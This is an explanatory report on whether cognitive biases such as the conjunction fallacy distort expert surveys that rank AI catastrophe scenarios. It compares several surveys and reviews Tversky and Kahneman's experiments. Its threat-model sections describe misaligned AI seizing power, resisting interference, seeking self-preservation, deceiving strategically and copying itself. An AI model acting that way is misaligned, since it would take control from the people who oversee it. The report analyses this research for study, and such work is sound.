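# How cognitive biases shape expert rankings of AI catastrophe scenarios

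## How could anyone tell that a ranking of AI catastrophes is biased?

An expert ranking of AI catastrophe scenarios orders the ways artificial intelligence could cause very large-scale damage, such as killing millions of people or permanently ending human control over the future. Researchers usually collect these rankings by surveying people who build or study AI. They describe several scenarios and ask how probable each one is, how severe it would be, or how much it worries the respondent. These questions can produce different orders, so in this section "ranking" means an order by probability unless the text says otherwise.

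A cognitive bias is an error that people repeatedly make in the same direction. Roy-Stang and Davies (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, adopt a definition in which a biased mind reliably distorts "some aspect of objective reality". This makes it hard to call a ranking of AI catastrophes biased, because the catastrophes have not happened and there is no reality yet to compare the ranking with.

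### What the experts put in order

A threat model describes how AI could cause a catastrophe, including who or what acts, by what steps, and with what result. A "scenario" is a threat model as a survey describes it to respondents. Some threat models are close to engineering documents. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), its guidance on cyberattacks, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, wants companies to write down the sequence of steps an attacker must take and the assumptions behind it. The entry on *threat models* at LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place, defines the term more loosely as "a story of how a particular risk (e.g. AI) plays out".

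Three examples show how much these accounts can differ. In the first, a misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues objectives its developers did not intend, takes power from the people who built it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reason for expecting trouble from such a system: acquiring resources, staying in operation and resisting interference help with almost any objective, so a sufficiently goal-directed system will tend to do all of them. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out the argument in six premises. The fifth is that the problem grows until all of humanity is disempowered, and the sixth is that this would be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He put the chance of such a catastrophe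 by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

In the second scenario, people cause the harm with AI's help. A small group wants to make a biological weapon but lacks the skill. An AI system gives them instructions and finds mistakes in their laboratory work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a test in which OpenAI's model o3 did better than 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. It also describes obstacles the group would still face, such as getting equipment and regulated materials.

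The third scenario involves no attack. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people's labour. As AI replaces that labour, that need disappears. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to keep its citizens represented, and companies that grow rich from AI can use their money to influence policy so that AI replaces even more people. Humans could permanently lose their influence without any AI system plotting to take it.

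### Why the order matters

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites two standard risk-management guides on how to allocate limited money and staff. In its AI framework, the US standards institute NIST tells organisations to triage risks. The international standard ISO 31000 advises them to weight each risk's impact by its likelihood and to divide their effort in proportion to expected harm.

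The division matters because work against one threat may do little against another. In December 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, counted twelve companies with published safety policies. The policies METR studied rely on capability thresholds. A company tests whether its model is close to being able, for example, to help with a biological weapon or copy itself autonomously, and adds safeguards if it is. That suits the first two threat models. The slow loss of influence needs no sudden jump in ability, so a capability threshold could easily miss it, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that even aligning every AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it.

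Reducing one threat may even increase another. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that a would-be dictator cannot use an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly the full range of human abilities) that ignores orders. Alignment research makes a takeover by the AGI less likely, but it may also make the AGI more useful to such a person. The size of this trade-off depends on circumstances and needs empirical study. But a funder who wrongly ranks takeover above misuse could be paying for work that increases the greater danger.

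### Two rules of probability

Two rules do most of the work in testing judgments of this kind. The first is that a conjunction, two things both being true, is never likelier than either of them alone. In symbols,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A).

P(B given A), the conditional probability of B if A is true, cannot exceed 1. Suppose an expert gives a 10% chance that an AI system seizes control of a major state by 2050, and a 40% chance that such a seizure, if it happens, was caused by a race between two companies. The chance of a seizure caused by such a race is then 40% of 10%, or 4%. Adding the race to the scenario cannot raise the probability above 10%, however natural a cause it may seem.

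The second rule is that probabilities must sum to 100% when the options are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility. For example, an expert might be asked which kind of AI catastrophe would come first, assuming one happens this century. The expert might answer 35% for takeover, 40% for an AI-aided attack, 15% for slow loss of influence, and 10% for "something else", which makes the list complete.

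The rule does not apply when options overlap, as they often do in surveys. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", and note that an AI system helping to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. Experts can therefore give such categories figures that add up to more than 100% without making a mistake.

### Accuracy and coherence

One of the two ways to test a probability judgment is to compare it with what happens, which gives results that are hard to dispute. People are well calibrated if, for example, events they give a 20% chance happen about a fifth of the time. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) reports a study of physicians who estimated the chance of pneumonia in 1,531 patients with a cough. Where the physicians were most confident, their estimates averaged 88%, but fewer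 than 20% of the patients had pneumonia.

Detecting bias from outcomes takes many cases with known outcomes, however, and there are none for AI catastrophes. Even waiting until 2070 would help little. Suppose the catastrophe Carlsmith described has not happened by then. Someone who had put its probability at 5% would have given that result a 95% chance, and someone who had said 10% would have given it a 90% chance. The evidence would favour the lower estimate by only 0.95 to 0.90, or about 1.06 to 1. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, quotes a 1987 remark by the psychologist Paul Slovic that the worst consequences of new technologies are rare and often delayed, and so hard to assess statistically.

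There is some indirect evidence. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of properties that a takeover would need, such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". They say this is a grade of the evidence, not a probability. None of the studies scored high on whether its findings would carry over to real use, and Uuk and colleagues doubt that anyone could responsibly run a study that did for the most dangerous properties. In research on biological weapons, the law and the danger of publishing results push researchers towards harmless substitute tasks. This evidence should inform an expert's estimate, but it cannot show how accurate that estimate is.

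The other test is whether judgments are coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability and stay the same when only the description of an event changes. Researchers can apply this test without waiting to see what happens. Suppose a researcher splits a panel of experts at random. One half estimates the chance that an AI system seizes control of a major state by 2050, and the other half estimates the chance that it does so after a race between two companies. The second event is one way the first could happen, so it can't be more likely. If the second half's average estimate is higher by more than chance differences between the halves could explain, the panel as a whole is incoherent. The split has to be random because otherwise the estimates might differ only because the two halves disagree, and disagreement between experts is not incoherence.

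Incoherence proves that a set of judgments contains an error, but the researcher can't tell from it which half went wrong. The mention of a race may have led the second half to overestimate the risk. It may also have reminded them of a real route to disaster that the first half forgot, in which case the lower figure is the wrong one.

Passing the coherence test proves even less, because a respondent who knows nothing about AI can pass by giving each of four exclusive options 25%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts two AI researchers: Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. Each can be coherent, as long as Yampolskiy gives a 1% chance to there being no such catastrophe and LeCun gives it nearly 100%, but their estimates cannot both be close to the truth.

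The form of the experts' answers also limits which errors anyone can check for. Experts who only rank scenarios can still break the first rule by placing a detailed version of an event above the plain version, but they cannot break the second because they have given no numbers to add up.

### Biases that change the order and biases that do not

Suppose an unbiased panel would assign these chances to three mutually exclusive scenarios over the century. The numbers are invented.

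| Scenario | Unbiased | Every estimate doubled | Only takeover doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-aided attack | 8% | 16% | 8% |
| AI takeover | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Slow loss of influence | 4% | 8% | 4% |

A general dread of AI might double every estimate. The panel would then badly overstate how dangerous the century is but still rank the scenarios correctly. A bias that affects only takeover, perhaps because respondents have seen it in so many films, can move it from second place to first. To do so, it must multiply the takeover estimate by more than 1.6. A factor of 1.5 would raise takeover from 5% to 7.5%, still below attack at 8%.

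A bias in the overall level of the estimates can still misdirect money. If dread adds ten percentage points to each estimate instead of doubling it, the figures become 18%, 15% and 14%. The order stays the same, but a funder who divides a budget in proportion to probability would give attacks 38% of the money instead of 47%. The same bias can reverse a ranking by expected harm. If a takeover would be one and a half times as bad as an attack, attack ranks first on the unbiased figures, with a score of 8 against 7.5 for takeover. With ten points added to each probability, takeover ranks first, with 22.5 against 18.

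All three columns of the table are coherent if "no catastrophe" is assigned the remaining probability. So a bias that every respondent shares, and that persists however the question is worded, can reverse a ranking and still pass every coherence test. The tests detect only distortions whose cause a researcher can vary, such as the amount of detail in a description or the list of options.

### Which biases might be at work

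Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, reviewed experiments on errors of judgment and considered how each error would affect estimates of the risk of global catastrophe. He suggests that some errors would make these estimates too high or too low overall. For example, people judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can recall examples, and since nobody remembers a human extinction, Yudkowsky expects people to underrate extinction risks in general.

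Other biases would change the order of the ranking. If experts commit the conjunction fallacy, judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone, they will rank detailed scenarios too high relative to plainer ones. He also suspects that people treat films such as *Terminator* as though they were past cases, which would push machine takeover up the ranking. For rankings by severity or concern, he points to experiments on scope neglect, the tendency to respond to a problem without much regard to its size. Three groups offered an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. If experts' concern varies as little with scale, they will hardly rank a threat to a hundred million people above a threat to ten million.

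His most direct evidence about a ranking comes from his own. When he first thought about future technologies, he expected the greatest benefits from AI and felt no anxiety about it, while an engineered virus worried him more than the misuse of nanotechnology. After years of detailed work, his view of the benefits was much the same, but the order of his worries had reversed. He attributes the early order to the affect heuristic, in which a general good or bad feeling about something determines both how useful and how risky it seems. This is one man's recollection, and his later order might be the mistaken one.

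Roy-Stang and Davies extend the list to twenty headings and apply each to AI developers, safety researchers and policymakers. Their examples are hypothetical. For instance, decision-makers might think it more likely that one particular company will build AGI than that anyone will, and so write rules for that company when they should cover all of them. A weakness of the review is that many of its predictions allow for error in either direction. Repeated headlines may make AI seem too dangerous or too safe, depending on their content, and seeing patterns in random events may cause needless alarm or unwarranted reassurance. These predictions may well be true of people, but they don't help identify which scenario in a given ranking is placed too high.

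Neither work tests AI experts for these biases. The findings Yudkowsky cites come from undergraduates, physicians, engineers and stock analysts, among others, and he wrote in 2008 that no experimental literature specific to existential risks existed yet. Seventeen years later, Roy-Stang and Davies were still proposing such experiments. One would compare people's answers about "AGI will be created by Meta this century" with their answers about "AGI will be created this century". It is reasonable to guess that AI experts share these biases, since other experts have shown some of them.

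Yudkowsky feared that people would use his list of biases to dismiss facts they disliked. He cites experiments by the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, in which politically knowledgeable people were more prone to biased reasoning because they had more arguments to use against unwelcome facts. Almost any estimate can be attributed to some bias. Critics can blame films if they think takeover ranks too high, or experts' inability to imagine a break with ordinary life if they think it ranks too low. Yudkowsky advised finding the factual errors in a view before offering a psychological explanation of it.

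## What have surveys of AI catastrophe scenarios found?

Few researchers have asked experts to compare AI catastrophe scenarios, and those who did asked different questions. The largest recent comparison, by Saeri and colleagues, appeared in June 2026. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can change their answers after seeing the group's answers and reasons between rounds.

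### Harm over the next five years

Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Panelists needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. Some volunteered through a public form, and the researchers acknowledge that these volunteers may worry about AI risks more than other experts do.

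The list had 24 risks, from toxic content to weapons. Experts rated the harm from a risk only if they said they had relevant knowledge, so a different group judged each risk. Environmental harm had 34 raters and lack of transparency had 163.

Each rater divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that a risk might cause by September 2030: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. For deaths, "substantial" meant 1 to 99, "severe" meant up to a million, and "catastrophic" meant more than a million. Financial losses above $100 billion, or an intangible harm such as the collapse of democracy worldwide, also counted as catastrophic. Raters did this once for "business as usual", in which companies and governments add no new safeguards, and once for a future in which they take cost-effective measures.

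To rank the risks, the researchers numbered the levels 1 to 5 and averaged them, using the points as weights. These five came out highest under business as usual:

| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) | Experts in the area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 120 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 68 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 84 |
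| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 80 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 71 |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that can deceive people, design weapons or copy themselves, whether the harm comes from a criminal, a misaligned system or an accident. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between companies or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. "False information" covers only errors that AI systems spread inadvertently, since deliberate disinformation is listed separately.

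The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. These estimates are high partly because the threshold for catastrophe is low. An event that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would qualify, though it would be far less severe than the end of human control over the future. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it after pilot testing because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. They also note that forecasting tournaments with a much stricter definition, about 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

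The order of the top five is uncertain. Only 0.05 points separate the first from the fifth, and the intervals for their chances of catastrophe all overlap. The average also hides how likely experts think catastrophe is. If one expert splits 100 points evenly between "substantial" and "severe", and another puts 75 on "substantial" and 25 on "catastrophic", both average 3.5, although only the second sees any chance of catastrophe. The averaging treats a catastrophic outcome as five-thirds as bad as a substantial one, even though it could kill more than ten thousand times as many people.

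Ranking the risks by their chance of catastrophe therefore gives a different list. Misalignment, the risk closest to the takeover scenario, is not in the top five by severity, but its chance of catastrophe under business as usual was about 17%, higher than for false information and about the same as for competitive dynamics.

The ranking changes again under different policy assumptions. With cost-effective measures in place, the panel's estimates fell to 9% for misalignment and 7% for competitive dynamics. The estimate for environmental harm stayed at 12%, the same as for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of these measures short and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. An expert who expects good safety regulation and one who expects none could therefore rank the same risks differently even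 if they agree about the technology.

In a separate question, all 272 experts saw the whole list and picked up to three risks that most concerned them over the same five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, though only 26.8% of the experts chose it. Power centralization followed at 23.5%, then disinformation and influence at 22.1%, while loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities tied at 21.6%. Competitive dynamics and false information were in the top five by severity but not by concern.

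### Which catastrophe, if there is one

An older study, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021), came closer to a strict ranking of threat models. In August 2020, the researchers contacted 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 responded. Respondents were asked to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and to estimate how likely it was that each of the survey's scenarios was the one that had happened.

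- **"Superintelligence".** A single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable of dominating the world, and the future then contains very little of what people value. The name comes from Nick Bostrom's book.
- **Part 2 of "What failure looks like".** Developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence. Once capable enough, the systems fail catastrophically, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described this in an essay of that title.
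- **Part 1 of "What failure looks like".** AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about, and humans permanently lose some of their influence. Cases in which either of the two scenarios above also occurs do not count.
- **War.** Humans fight a war that developments in AI have made worse, and it would not have become an existential catastrophe without them. The immediate cause is deliberate human action, such as using nuclear or AI-enabled weapons.
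- **Misuse.** One or more actors intentionally misuse AI and cause the catastrophe, outside a war of the kind just described.

Respondents could also give a probability to "other scenarios", the catch-all option for everything not listed.

The five scenarios got similar figures, with medians between 10% and 12.5% and means between 15% and 18%. "Other scenarios" got the highest figures, with a median of 20% and a mean of 25%. Some respondents described the other scenarios they had in mind, most of which had never appeared in a public write-up.

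Few of the researchers thought the scenarios were about equally likely, even though these averages are similar. Almost all (96%) gave at least one scenario a probability of 10% or less, and 64% did so for at least three. For every scenario, at least one researcher gave a probability of 70% or more. The mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance between an individual's answer and the group's mean, ranged from 9 to 18 percentage points. Clarke and colleagues compare this with the roughly 28 points that would have resulted if the respondents had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different option. By this measure, disagreement was about a third to two-thirds of what it would have been under complete polarisation.

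The respondents had little confidence in their estimates. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as one is about a fair die).

The published account of the survey does not mention any rule that the six answers had to sum to 100%. The means add up to between 100% and 115%, but this does not show whether there was such a rule. Clarke and colleagues asked people to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, so each mean comes from a slightly different group, and the total could exceed 100% even if every complete set of answers summed to 100%. The scenarios overlap somewhat, as the researchers point out, which could also push the total above 100%.

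Adding the published medians would underestimate how much weight respondents gave to misaligned AI as a whole. For the three scenarios in which misaligned AI takes control or erodes human influence, the separate medians sum to at most 37.5%. When the researchers instead added up each person's answers for those three, the median total was 50%. The two figures can differ because someone who puts 70% on one scenario has a high total but barely moves the medians for the other two.

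Converting these answers into overall probabilities for each scenario can reverse a group's ranking, even though it leaves each expert's own ranking unchanged. An expert's conditional probabilities are all multiplied by the same overall chance of an AI catastrophe, but that chance differs between experts. Suppose one hypothetical expert gives catastrophe a 50% chance and says that, if it happens, the cause is 60% likely to be takeover and 40% likely to be misuse. A second gives catastrophe a 2% chance, with takeover 20% likely to be the cause and misuse 80%. Averaging their conditional answers puts misuse ahead, 60% to 40%, but averaging their overall probabilities puts takeover ahead, 15.2% to 10.8%, because the first expert's higher estimate of catastrophe gives their views more weight.

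*Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten that draws on fuller unpublished results, reports that the surveyed researchers' estimates of the probability of an AI-related catastrophe ranged from 0.1% to 100%, with a median of about 10%. The post also reports that respondents gave slightly more weight to risks related to their own fields. Those in government and policy gave more weight to war and misuse, while those in technical work gave more to the difficulty of giving AI the right goals. The differences were on the order of 10% versus 15%. They might reflect bias, or people might have chosen their fields because they were already more concerned about those risks.

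Clarke and colleagues advised readers to take the results cautiously. Clarke's *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk* reports that they revised the questions through about ten trial sessions but would still do many things differently. One problem was the definition of an AI catastrophe, which covered any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. Taken literally, this includes a nuclear war that a well-designed AI would have prevented. The researchers meant to include such cases but conceded that their instructions had not made this clear.

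The results also predate ChatGPT by more than two years, and opinion was already changing. Sixty-nine percent of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" since their first year in the field. They may have come to doubt the scenario or to expect some other catastrophe to happen first.

### How much concern a scenario deserves

In the largest survey by number of respondents, the question comparing scenarios covered neither severity nor probability. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the survey, which the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at any of six leading AI venues the previous year. Of 18,459 people with working email addresses, 2,778 (15%) replied. To keep the survey short, AI Impacts gave most questions to random subsets of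 respondents, and 1,345 people answered the one about scenarios.

Those people saw eleven scenarios and said how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. The share who answered "substantial" or "extreme" was highest for these:

- the spread of false information, such as deepfakes (86%);
- manipulation of large-scale public opinion (79%);
- AI that lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses (73%);
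- authoritarian rulers who use AI to control their populations (73%);
- worsening economic inequality (71%).

None of these is an AI takeover. This doesn't show that respondents thought takeover unlikely, because they were rating their concern about each scenario, not its probability. Grace and colleagues note that a scenario might worry people because it would be especially disastrous, because it is especially likely, or both, and the answers don't show which. Deepfakes already existed in 2023, so a respondent could be sure of the threat and rate it as a substantial concern without expecting anything close to a catastrophe. In the same survey, the median respondent gave a 5% or 10% chance, depending on the question, that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power.

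Critics objected mainly to those extinction questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the survey and regretted it, complained that the questions did not specify how people would die out. This criticism applies less to the concern question, which listed particular harms. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that the survey had left out the main AI ethics conferences, an objection that applies to both kinds of question. Researchers who study discrimination by AI might well have put it higher on the list of concerns, though the survey does not show by how much.

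Respondents who quit partway through are a smaller concern. In its *FAQ* on the survey's methods, AI Impacts says that 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the final page. It calculates that the median answer to the extinction questions would be 5% even if all the missing answers had come from the least concerned people. This calculation does not cover the 85% of invitees who never replied.

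Two more recent studies also collected concerns, but on narrower subjects. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a Delphi study on the future of AI governance in Europe, asked its panel about risks to democratic societies. Of the panel, 55% were especially concerned about concentration of power, 46% about disinformation, 41% about algorithmic discrimination and 32% about economic disruption. Several panelists said they were more concerned about near-term and medium-term harms to society than about existential risk. Because the question was about democracy, the result is weak evidence of how the panel would rank concentration of power against, for example, an engineered pandemic.

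*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with AI researchers about AI systems that take over AI research itself. In 18 transcripts, interviewees worried that such automation would amplify all other AI risks, and in 17 they feared that AI development would outrun human ability to understand or control it. Concentration of power came up in only six, as did the loss of human jobs and relevance. These are counts of what people mentioned, and someone who did not mention a danger may still think it serious. The most frequent concern is also hard to place in a ranking of scenarios, because it is about a development that would make all of them more likely.

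### Can the orders be compared?

| Survey | Who answered | List | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke and colleagues, 2020 | 75 AI safety and governance researchers | 5 scenarios and "other" | Probability, given an existential catastrophe due to AI | Medians of 10–12.5%; "other" 20% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 1,345 authors at AI venues | 11 scenarios | Concern deserved over thirty years | False information first (86%) |
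| Saeri and colleagues, 2025, severity | 34 to 163 experts per risk | 24 risks | Level of harm within five years | Three risks level at 3.49 out of 5 |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025, concern | 272 experts | 24 risks | Up to three top concerns over five years | Weapons and cyberattacks first (26.8%) |

False information ranks first in AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers and fifth by severity in the 2025 panel, and it was not on the 2020 list. These differences need not come from bias, because one coherent expert could give answers that differ as much. Suppose she is sure that AI-generated falsehoods will cause at least substantial harm by 2030, with a 10% chance of a catastrophe as Saeri and colleagues define it. She thinks a takeover has a 2% chance of happening by then and will otherwise do negligible harm. On their severity scale, falsehoods score 3.2 and takeover 1.08. If she also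 believes that a takeover would permanently ruin humanity's future and that falsehoods never could, she will rank takeover far ahead on the 2020 question. On the AI Impacts question, she could honestly give either order, depending on whether likelihood or damage matters more to her.

The lists also divide up the risks differently. The 2020 scenarios mostly describe who acts and how it ends. The 24 risks of 2025 include causes, such as a race between developers, alongside the harms those causes might produce. An AI takeover that followed such a race could raise the ratings for competitive dynamics, misalignment and dangerous capabilities. A slow loss of human influence could count under power centralization, unemployment or loss of human agency. A threat model can therefore seem less important on the longer list only because its probability is spread over several entries.

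The two surveys could have produced different rankings even if they had asked the same question, because their respondents differed. The 2020 respondents came from organisations that work on AI safety and governance, while the 2023 respondents came from the AI field at large. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. AI safety researchers averaged 1.57, while academics and engineers both averaged above 3.

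The fairest available comparison is between the two rankings from the 2025 panel, which used the same list of risks, time horizon and pool of experts. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked 20th by severity but 8th by concern. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside people's own expertise may have been more salient to them, or that experts care about harms the severity scale does not fully capture. The first explanation could involve a bias, but the second need not. These explanations can't be separated with this data, because the two rankings differed in both the question and who could answer it. Only the 111 experts who claimed knowledge of overreliance could rate its severity, while all 272 could choose it as a concern.

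## Does adding detail make a scenario seem likelier, and does multiplying steps cure it?

Some scenarios in the 2020 survey by Clarke and colleagues required more things to go wrong than others. "Superintelligence" needed both a hostile AI system and a rapid rise to dominance, while misuse needed only a deliberate act with catastrophic results. "Superintelligence" could still be the likelier of the two, because neither scenario is a special case of the other. But under the conjunction rule, no scenario can be likelier than any of its parts, so respondents should have lowered their estimate of a scenario's likelihood for each condition that might not hold. Psychologists have found that people often raise their estimates when conditions are added.

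### Linda and the doctors

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) told students about Linda, a fictitious, outspoken woman who had studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students then ranked eight statements about her by probability, including that she is a bank teller and that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Of 88 undergraduates with no training in statistics, 89% ranked her being a feminist bank teller as more probable than her being a bank teller. That ranking cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

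Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy and attributed it to the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how probable something is by how well it matches a mental picture. Linda does not sound like a bank teller, but she sounds a little more like a feminist bank teller, so the added detail improves the match even though fewer people fit it. When another group of students ranked the same statements by how closely Linda resembled a typical member of each class, 85% put feminist bank teller above bank teller. When Tversky and Kahneman dropped the description and called Linda only a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone avoided the mistake.

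Training gave limited protection. Among doctoral students in decision science, who had taken advanced courses in probability, 85% made the same mistake as the undergraduates. A different group of 64 graduate students who had studied some statistics did better when they rated only the two critical statements side by side, but 36% still rated the feminist bank teller higher.

Knowledge of the subject did not help either. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 hospital doctors short case histories and asked them to rank symptoms by how likely the patient was to have them. One patient had a blood clot in the lung after an operation. Such a clot typically causes shortness of breath but very rarely partial paralysis. The doctors tended to rank "shortness of breath and partial paralysis" above partial paralysis alone, and across five such problems they made this kind of error 91% of the time on average.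 When Tversky and Kahneman showed another 24 doctors their own errors, most were surprised and dismayed.

These rates do not measure how often experts make the mistake in ordinary work, because Tversky and Kahneman designed the problems to produce it. They paired an unlikely feature with one that fitted the description very well.

### The forecasters in Istanbul

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman ran a test much closer to a survey about AI catastrophes. The subjects were 115 people at the Second International Congress on Forecasting in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts from industry, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely break off diplomatic relations in 1983. The others estimated how likely it was that, in 1983, Russia would invade Poland and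 the two powers would completely break off relations. Everyone answered on a nine-point scale that ran from less than 0.01% to 50% or more.

The forecasters gave the suspension alone an average estimate of 0.14%, and the suspension with the invasion 0.47%. Both figures are geometric means, which are less sensitive to a few very high answers than ordinary averages are. The forecasters also judged a fall in oil consumption, and 245 Canadian students had answered similar questions a few months earlier. In each case, different people saw the two versions.

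| Who judged | Plain event, in 1983 | Estimate | Version with a cause | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | US and Soviet Union suspend relations | 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and they suspend relations | 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls 30% | 0.36% |
| Students | A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | A California earthquake causes a flood that drowns over 1,000 | 3.1% |

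The longer version of the diplomatic question got more than three times the estimate of the shorter one. That is the smallest the error could be, because relations could also break without an invasion of Poland. Suppose the forecasters thought a break was equally likely to happen with or without an invasion. If 0.47% was right for a break with an invasion, the shorter version should have received 0.94%, almost seven times what the first group gave it. As with any incoherence, the gap does not show which group was nearer the truth.

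Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to the judgments that AI experts make. The subjects were professionals, the event was rare and political, and each person saw only one version, so nobody could notice the contradiction. But the subjects were not AI experts, and they answered a few quick questions outside their specialties. The added detail was also a cause of the event, which may affect judgment differently from other kinds of detail.

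### Five likely steps

A scenario of AI takeover usually has more than two parts. Suppose one has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole sequence is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33,

or 33%. A reader who nods at every step can easily come away thinking that the whole story is likely, when it will probably not happen. With ten such steps the chance is 11%.

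One explanation for the mistake is that people average probabilities instead of multiplying them. Someone who averages will give this story 80% however many steps it has. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) cites an experiment in which simple averaging accounted for about 49% of the variation in people's judgments of conjunctions. It also cites a computer simulation in which averaging often did about as well as the correct calculation when the component probabilities were themselves uncertain. So averaging may be a reasonable habit in ordinary life, but it fails badly on a long chain because the average does not fall as steps are added.

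Yudkowsky points out that detail can also make safety seem likelier than it is. People may say that a technology is safe because of A, B, C, D and E, when the failure of any one would be enough for disaster. If each has an 80% chance of holding, given that the others do, the chance of safety is again 33%. An expert who ranks AI takeover low because companies will test their models, governments will act on the results and rivals will agree to wait may be making the same mistake that others make about takeover itself, if safety requires all of those protections rather than any one of them.

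### Did people misread the question?

In *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* (1999), the psychologists Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer doubt that most of these people made an error. They argue that "probable" has many everyday meanings, including "plausible" and "believable". A listener normally assumes that a speaker includes information for a reason, and Linda's description would be irrelevant if the question were only about which class of people is larger. A cooperative listener therefore takes the question to be which statement fits the description better, and on that reading "feminist bank teller" is a sensible answer.

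To test this, they gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, 15 of whom broke the conjunction rule. They then asked the students to explain the task to an imaginary participant who did not know the word "probability". Only 7 of the 39 paraphrases were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 students who broke the rule gave no mathematical paraphrase. This supports the objection, but the sample was small, and the students paraphrased the word after giving their answers, so some may have described what they had done rather than what they had first understood.

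Hertwig also objected that "and" can mean "or" in ordinary speech. People who invite "friends and colleagues" to a party mean anyone who is either. Someone who read "bank tellers and active feminists" that way would be right to give it a higher number than "bank tellers" alone.

The dispute now concerned both the problem's wording and its request for a probability. Gigerenzer had proposed that people make fewer such errors when they estimate frequencies, for example how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers. Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 with an experiment in which students estimated frequencies. Most students who judged both bank tellers and feminist bank tellers obeyed the rule, but when separate groups judged one category each, the conjunction again got the higher estimate. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that seeing both categories had let the first group notice that one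 contained the other. Hertwig repeated the comparison between groups, and the effect disappeared when the wording was clearer. His students' average estimates per 1,000 women were 132 for "bank tellers", 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists", and 125 for "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement".

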